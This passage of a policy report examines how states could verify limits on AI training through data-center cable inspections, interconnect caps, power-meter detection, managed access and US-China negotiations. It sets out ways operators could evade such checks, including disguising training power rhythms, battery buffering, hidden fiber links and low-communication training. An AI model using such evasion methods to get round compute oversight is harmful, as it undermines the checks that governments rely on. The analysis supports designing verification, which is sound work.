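Image traffic can exceed the lower proposed cap of 125 KB/s. The prototype peaked at 700 KB/s on a server with only two accelerators. If a pod of 128 accelerators produced images at the same rate per accelerator, its peaks would reach about 45 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart's low-communication training run needs less than that, so no single cap could allow the images and block the training. They suggest making most pods text-only and watching the others more closely.

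| Traffic crossing a pod's boundary, in one direction | MB/s |
|---|---|
| Text serving, Llama 3.1 405B | 0.085 |
| *Cap proposed by Scher and Thiergart* | 0.125 |
| Low-communication training | 13 |
| Image generation, scaled up from the prototype | up to 45 |
| *Cap proposed by Lucid Computing* | 125 |
| Serving with the model split between two pods | 1,300 |
| Serving with prompts processed in another pod | 21,000 |
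| Ordinary training | 131,000 |

Any cap low enough to be useful would also make loading weights too slow. At 1 Gb/s, a 6 TB model would take about 13 hours to load. Scher and Thiergart propose an occasional fast mode, but a link fast enough to load a model is also fast enough to exchange a full set of gradients. With one exchange every 48 hours, nearly 28,000 training steps would pass between exchanges, far more than any published method tolerates, so the risk is small if the fast periods are short and rare. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a stricter arrangement, in which a server that the inspectors trust receives the weights, confirms that they belong to an allowed model, and passes them on. The server would have to compare the file with a registered fingerprint, since the averaged weights from a secret training run look like any other model file.

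### Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and training inside a pod

The traffic estimates for training all concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then usually improve the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the computing goes into writing the attempts. The pods doing this receive prompts and return text, as they would when serving customers, so neither a cable inspection nor a cap would reveal anything unusual.

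The cap still slows one part of reinforcement learning, which is sending the new weights after each update to the pods that write the attempts. For a Llama-sized model, sending a full set to a pod takes 75 days at 1 Mb/s but less than two hours at 1 Gb/s. A technique called LoRA shortens this by training only a small set of added weights. If these came to 1 percent of the model, an update would take 18 hours to send at 1 Mb/s and about a minute at 1 Gb/s. Reinforcement learning across pods looks slow but perhaps possible under the lower cap and easy under the higher one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave a full analysis to later work and say that interconnect limits may not be effective against these methods.

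Scher and Thiergart are also concerned that developers might come to use most of their computing to generate high-quality training text with existing models, and only a small share for training. An interconnect limit would not slow down generating this text.

Training inside one pod doesn't touch the cap at all, so only the pod's size limits it. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at best, and large runs achieve about 40 percent of this. At that rate, a pod of 128 would take the following times:

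| Training run | Operations | Time in one pod |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on fine-tuning in one proposed agreement | 10^23 | 23 days |
| Limit on pretraining in the same proposal | 10^24 | 7.5 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 24 years |

Rahman describes the proposed agreement, which would ban training above these limits. A single pod in a hall with perfect cabling could exceed the limit on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in just over three weeks, and all 16 pods could do so at once with different models. The same pod would need decades to pretrain a model like Llama 3.1. Faster accelerators will shorten these times, so an agreement would have to define a pod by its total computing power instead of a fixed number of chips.

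Developers could also try to combine sixteen separately trained pod-sized models, but Lucid Computing's analysis found no published method that matches the quality of training one large model. Under a strict cap, a passed inspection would therefore show that the operator's pretraining is limited to what each pod can do alone.

### What a power meter could add

Training also produces a regular pattern in a building's electricity use. In each step, the accelerators draw high power while they compute and then less while they exchange gradients, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Serving doesn't produce this pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

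Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that searches a meter's readings for this rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. The inspectors would own the meter and clamp it onto the building's power supply, so they would not have to trust the operator's equipment. The meter must take at least two readings per second. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training runs, the detector found at least 96 percent of them from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

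They also simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked well. In its strongest form, it hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute windows, but the detector still caught at least 87 percent of runs within a day. This disguise also makes training less efficient. In tests with a small model, reaching the same result took 93 to 267 percent more computing.

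All the power readings came from a computer model of a data center, because operators don't publish detailed measurements. The researchers wrote their own simulation of serving and have not checked it against real data. They list innocent causes of a training-like rhythm, including servers that only process prompts, large batches of requests run overnight, and the accelerators' power-control circuits. Permitted fine-tuning would also trigger the detector. An operator could hide the rhythm by placing batteries between the accelerators and the meter, and data centers may install these anyway to protect the electricity grid.

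For an interconnect limit, meters would be more useful on each pod than on the whole building. The simulated training run took up 90 percent of the computing load in most tests and never less than 20 percent. One of 16 pods accounts for only about 6 percent, and nobody has shown that the detector would notice a run that small. A meter on a pod's own supply would mostly measure the training run, whether the pod was training alone or taking part in a low-communication run. If inspectors tested each of the 16 pods separately every day, at the researchers' false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per one-day test, they could expect a false alarm about once every two months.

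Power readings would help much less with reinforcement learning. The model updates might show up in the readings, but the pods that generate the attempts would draw power like any others that serve a model. Inspectors would need network taps or the operator's records to tell whether the pods' text was for customers or for training.

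## What would inspections cost operators, and would states accept them?

Cable inspections would take up some of an operator's time and show outsiders facts about a site that companies and governments normally keep secret. On plausible assumptions, the lost time would cost little compared with what the data hall earns. Revealing secret information is the bigger obstacle, especially between the United States and China. Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on AI training that inspectors could check.

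### What inspectors would learn

The claim that checking wiring is less intrusive than checking workloads is partly right. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that a person standing next to a computer learns essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. But an inspector who traces fibers does learn a lot about the site. Counting accelerators shows how much computing power the operator has, and the empty floor space and spare power supply show how much it could add. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, warns in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that monitoring could reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work.

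Serial numbers can reveal who supplied the equipment, and that information would be particularly sensitive in China. Journalists used serial numbers to identify the banned Nvidia system in Shanghai, and an inspector with a full list could do the same for every accelerator in a Chinese hall. The operator might refuse inspection for that reason even if the hall complied with the interconnect limit. An agreement could forbid inspectors to share serial numbers with export-control officials, but the US government would probably dislike that condition.

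A port-by-port declaration would also help a saboteur. In the compliant version of the example hall, each pod depends on one fast switch, so the declaration identifies 16 devices whose failure would cripple all 2,048 accelerators. Inspectors would also learn where the power cables run and which fibers leave the building. Their tools are a risk too, because an eavesdropper can tap a fiber the same way a clip-on identifier reads it.

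In shared data centers, inspections would also affect tenants who never agreed to them. According to an article excerpted on Drudge Retort, a news discussion site, more than 90 percent of public data centers rent space to several companies, and these buildings hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. American and Chinese tenants may be one rack apart. The article warns that a tenant or technician with regular access could plant a device or swap a component. An inspector following fibers to the meet-me room would pass other tenants' racks with similar opportunities to tamper, and would see who those tenants were.

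Records from many visits reveal more than any single visit. Seal and repair logs show how often hardware fails, and monthly inventories show how fast a hall grows. Daley notes that analysts could combine such data with satellite images, hiring and publications to estimate a laboratory's schedule. The inspected side also has to worry about what future AI systems could infer from stored records.

Amodo, which builds tools for checking workloads, wants the parties to verify a few narrow claims without revealing model weights, customer data or unrelated details of the infrastructure. Cable inspectors can easily avoid the weights and data, but they need to see the infrastructure details. A commercial operator whose most valuable secret is its model might therefore prefer cable inspections, while a military operator might worry more about exposing details of the building.

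### What inspections would cost

The following estimate for the example hall uses assumed prices and times, not records from real inspections. It assumes that each accelerator earns $2 an hour, or about $36 million a year for a fully busy hall, and that inspectors visit monthly and trace 123 ports.

Four pairs of inspectors would need four escorts and four technicians. If each of those eight employees costs $1,000 a day and a visit takes two days, the operator would pay $16,000 per visit.

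Unplugging a link may stop the whole pod, because one model often runs across many accelerators. A random sample of 123 ports would include ports in nearly every pod. If each pod stayed out of service while inspectors traced its ports and then took half an hour to restart, the hall would lose about 18 pod-hours. That is 0.2 percent of a month's work and would cost about $4,700. Tracing all 2,048 fast links would raise the loss to about 1.5 percent. The loss would be smaller in newer networks that split each accelerator's connection into eight links, since the accelerator could keep using the other seven.

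Unplugging fibers can also damage them. Light in long-distance fiber travels through a core about nine micrometers wide, so a speck of dust can weaken or block the signal. Technicians have to clean and examine each connector before plugging it back in. If 1 percent of the unplugged links still needed a new cable or module, each visit would damage about one link, and tracing the whole hall would damage about 20, using up all the spare cables that Nvidia suggests keeping.

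The operator might blame inspectors for a link that fails a week after the inspection. To reduce such disputes, the operator's own technicians should do all the unplugging, and both sides should record the strength of the light in the fiber before and after.

Rebuilding a training hall as pods costs more than inspecting it. In a rail-optimized hall, technicians would have to move at least 1,792 cables and remove the 2,048 between switches. At five minutes per cable, this would take ten technicians about 32 hours, plus time to build separate storage and management networks and test everything. If the hall closed for a week, the operator would lose about $690,000 in earnings. The operator would also have 32 switches and about 2,000 transceiver modules it no longer needed, which inspectors would want off the site.

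The operator would also lose flexibility. A pod can't use another pod's server when one of its own fails, so each might keep one of its 16 servers in reserve. If a connected hall could manage with four spare servers in total, the pods would leave 12 more servers, or 96 accelerators, idle. An operator that now trains models at night, when fewer users send requests, would have to stop doing so.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
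|---|---|---|
| Staff for monthly visits | Eight people for two days at $1,000 a day | $190,000 a year |
| Downtime for monthly visits | 18 pod-hours per visit | $56,000 a year |
| Damaged links | 1 percent of those unplugged, $1,500 each | $22,000 a year |
| Rebuilding the hall as pods | One week closed, not counting new equipment | $690,000 once |
| Extra spare servers | 12 idle servers | $1.7 million a year |

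Monthly visits would cost about $270,000 a year, or less than 1 percent of the hall's earnings. Even at five times that amount, they would cost less than the idle servers. Operators would therefore have more reason to object to the interconnect limit than to the inspections.

### Managed access

States have already negotiated rules for inspecting sites that contain unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The rules, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, provide for "managed access", a compromise between access and secrecy.

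The inspected state must allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons, but it may not use this right to hide a violation. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item is harmless. For example, it can lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

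Inspectors must also start with the least intrusive methods, not seek or record clearly unrelated information, and not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The team can't include citizens of the state that requested the inspection or the state being inspected, although the requesting state sends an observer. A similar rule in an agreement between the United States and China would require inspectors from third countries.

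Several of the convention's measures would work in a data hall, with some risks.

| Measure in the convention | Use in a data hall | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cover sensitive equipment | Cover racks that belong to other customers | The cover could hide a switch |
| Log off computers and turn off displays | Show only device names and ports from the neighbor tables, with no traffic data | The operator controls what appears |
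| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Use a reader that shows only whether a transceiver matches the declaration | Both sides have to trust the reader |
| Let inspectors choose a set number of buildings | Let inspectors choose a set number of ports or pods | A small sample can miss a few links |
| Admit only individual inspectors to some areas | Send one inspector into a shared meet-me room | Nobody can confirm what that inspector saw |

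Inspectors could check every cable that enters a covered rack. If none comes from a pod, the rack's contents don't matter for an interconnect limit, unless there is a radio inside. A covered section of cable tray is harder to check because it could hide a connection between two fibers. Inspectors could count the fibers at both ends and measure them with a reflectometer, which would show most splices and splitters as a loss or reflection at a certain distance along the fiber. Putting other customers' cables in separate trays would be simpler.

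The operator could also keep most of its port list secret. Before the inspection, it would add a random number to each line of the list and give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the result, a short code that changes if anyone alters the line. After inspectors drew their sample, the operator would reveal only the chosen lines and their random numbers for inspectors to check against the fingerprints. With 123 of 2,048 ports in the sample, inspectors would see 6 percent of the list. But they could no longer compare the full list with vendors' shipment records.

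The convention's deadlines are far too long for inspecting cables, because ten technicians could restore a rail-only hall to isolated pods in 15 hours, and moved cables leave no chemical traces. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. At some declared facilities, the journey to the site can then take up to 24 hours and the briefing up to three, for a total of 39 hours with the minimum notice. At other sites, access can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives. The convention also exempts people leaving the site from inspection, so an employee could carry transceivers out in a pocket. A cable agreement would need shorter notice, along with the seals and cameras already described.

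Nor has the procedure had a real test. As of 2025, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection.

### Three inspections or seven?

In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's official history (*Summary of Print Volume VII*).

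The United States repeatedly lowered the number of inspections it sought under a nuclear test ban. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* lists a US suggestion of 20 in August 1960 and a demand for seven in February 1963. *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, adds that Washington had asked for ten in between. In April, a press report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, said that the United States and Britain had proposed a fixed total, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year.

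Better instruments explain part of the decline, but bargaining and confusion also mattered. The State Department history describes informal conversations, held without an interpreter, that left Soviet officials believing the American negotiator would accept two to four inspections. The negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten. In July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three he had offered. The two countries and Britain then signed a treaty that did not ban underground tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says this omission removed the need for on-site inspections.

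Daley concludes that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. Technical evidence limits the reasonable range, but officials choose the number within it.

In the example hall with 48 illicit ports, three visits that each trace 41 ports give the 95 percent chance of detection calculated earlier, and seven would give 99.9 percent. If the hall has only one illicit port, three visits give a 27 percent chance and seven give 52 percent, even when inspectors trace 205 ports per visit. A government worried about ordinary training networks could therefore accept three visits, while one worried about a single hidden cable might find even seven too few.

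The number of inspections allowed each year matters more if it applies to a whole country, as it did in the test-ban talks. Suppose a country has 100 declared halls and is cheating at one of them. Inspecting three randomly chosen halls a year would give a 3 percent chance of reaching that hall, and inspecting seven would give a 7 percent chance. Inspectors would need intelligence or other evidence to decide where to go.

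Opponents of an agreement can also use real technical doubts to demand more inspections than the other side will accept. During the test-ban talks, opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions. Low-communication training over a few slow cables could raise a similar dispute about AI. Critics could call any agreement worthless if its inspections fail to detect those cables, and supporters could reply that nobody has publicly trained a frontier model that way.

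### Is inspection workable now?

Scher and Thiergart are among the more optimistic researchers. They rated their version of an interconnect limit as less than two years from readiness. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start with relatively little preparation, but they expect states could evade checks built into chips or attached to them until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

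In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could already verify many kinds of AI agreement, such as those to pool resources. They think states can't yet verify rules on data-center computation, but expect this to be possible after about five years of serious effort. Their plan includes monitoring hardware in data centers and a jointly checked facility for confidential calculations.

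Their estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If they can, an interconnect limit is much less useful, and small data centers need checking too. Cable inspection is therefore closer to ready than their broader scheme only if the limit on training between pods still works.

*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a post by David (in Somerville) (2026), argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, because the technical tools aren't ready. Inspectors and satellites would then check that the centers stayed off. The writer is not an expert and relied heavily on AI for research, so the post is weak evidence about the technology. If its argument is right, operators might tolerate cable inspections because these could let them keep serving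 models during a pause.

Daley is more worried about what happens as monitoring improves. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. The rival's domestic critics cite this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can make the problem worse because it reveals more secrets in the same data.

Tracing fewer cables reveals less about a site's wiring but makes violations harder to find. If an operator persuades inspectors to trace 62 ports instead of 123, the inspectors see half as much of the wiring, but their chance of finding at least one of 48 illicit ports falls from 95 to about 77 percent.

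Daley proposes designing the checks so that inspectors learn whether a site complies without receiving the surrounding information, and so that the inspected side can confirm what they collected. He calls this filterability and says nobody has shown that it works against a hostile state. He also recommends that both sides test evasion methods together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did similar work for two decades before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. For cables, each side could try to hide links in a test hall and see how many the other found.

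Some Chinese researchers also support outside checks. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove facts about a model to outsiders without revealing its weights or data. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers examine checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, with input from governments and industry.

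### What governments have agreed to

After Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and neither quoted passage mentions inspections, limits on training or verification.

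US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments had planned their next exchange for November, but as of early December there seem to be no public reports that a formal session took place.

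Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, TechRadar, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Cable inspectors could not check compliance, since the same wiring can serve a weapon with or without human control.

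Official American policy seems to conflict with an interconnect limit. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A limit that applied equally would also stop those laboratories from training across pods. An unsigned article, Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models*, says Washington considers verification tools too immature for a treaty, but it gives no source.

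China has expressed general support for cooperation but has not proposed inspections. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called AI dialogue with the United States an important pathway and said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Free Times article describes Chinese distrust of Western verification technology, citing a 2025 dispute in which Nvidia faced criticism after American lawmakers proposed tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Physical inspection would avoid the fear of tracking and remote disabling, as long as inspectors brought no equipment they could leave behind.

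The main American initiative of 2026 is a voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September. The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026) reports that independent auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. On December 3, the companies pledged to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). These commitments cover the companies' models, not their data-center wiring, and give foreign governments no right to verify compliance.

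Experts expect modest progress. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, as saying that the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce several linked arrangements instead of a single arms-control treaty. It also notes that many Chinese agencies have a stake in AI but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The Institute for Progress, an American policy research group, recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. The two governments could prepare these measures and practice them on a test hall before agreeing on any limit.
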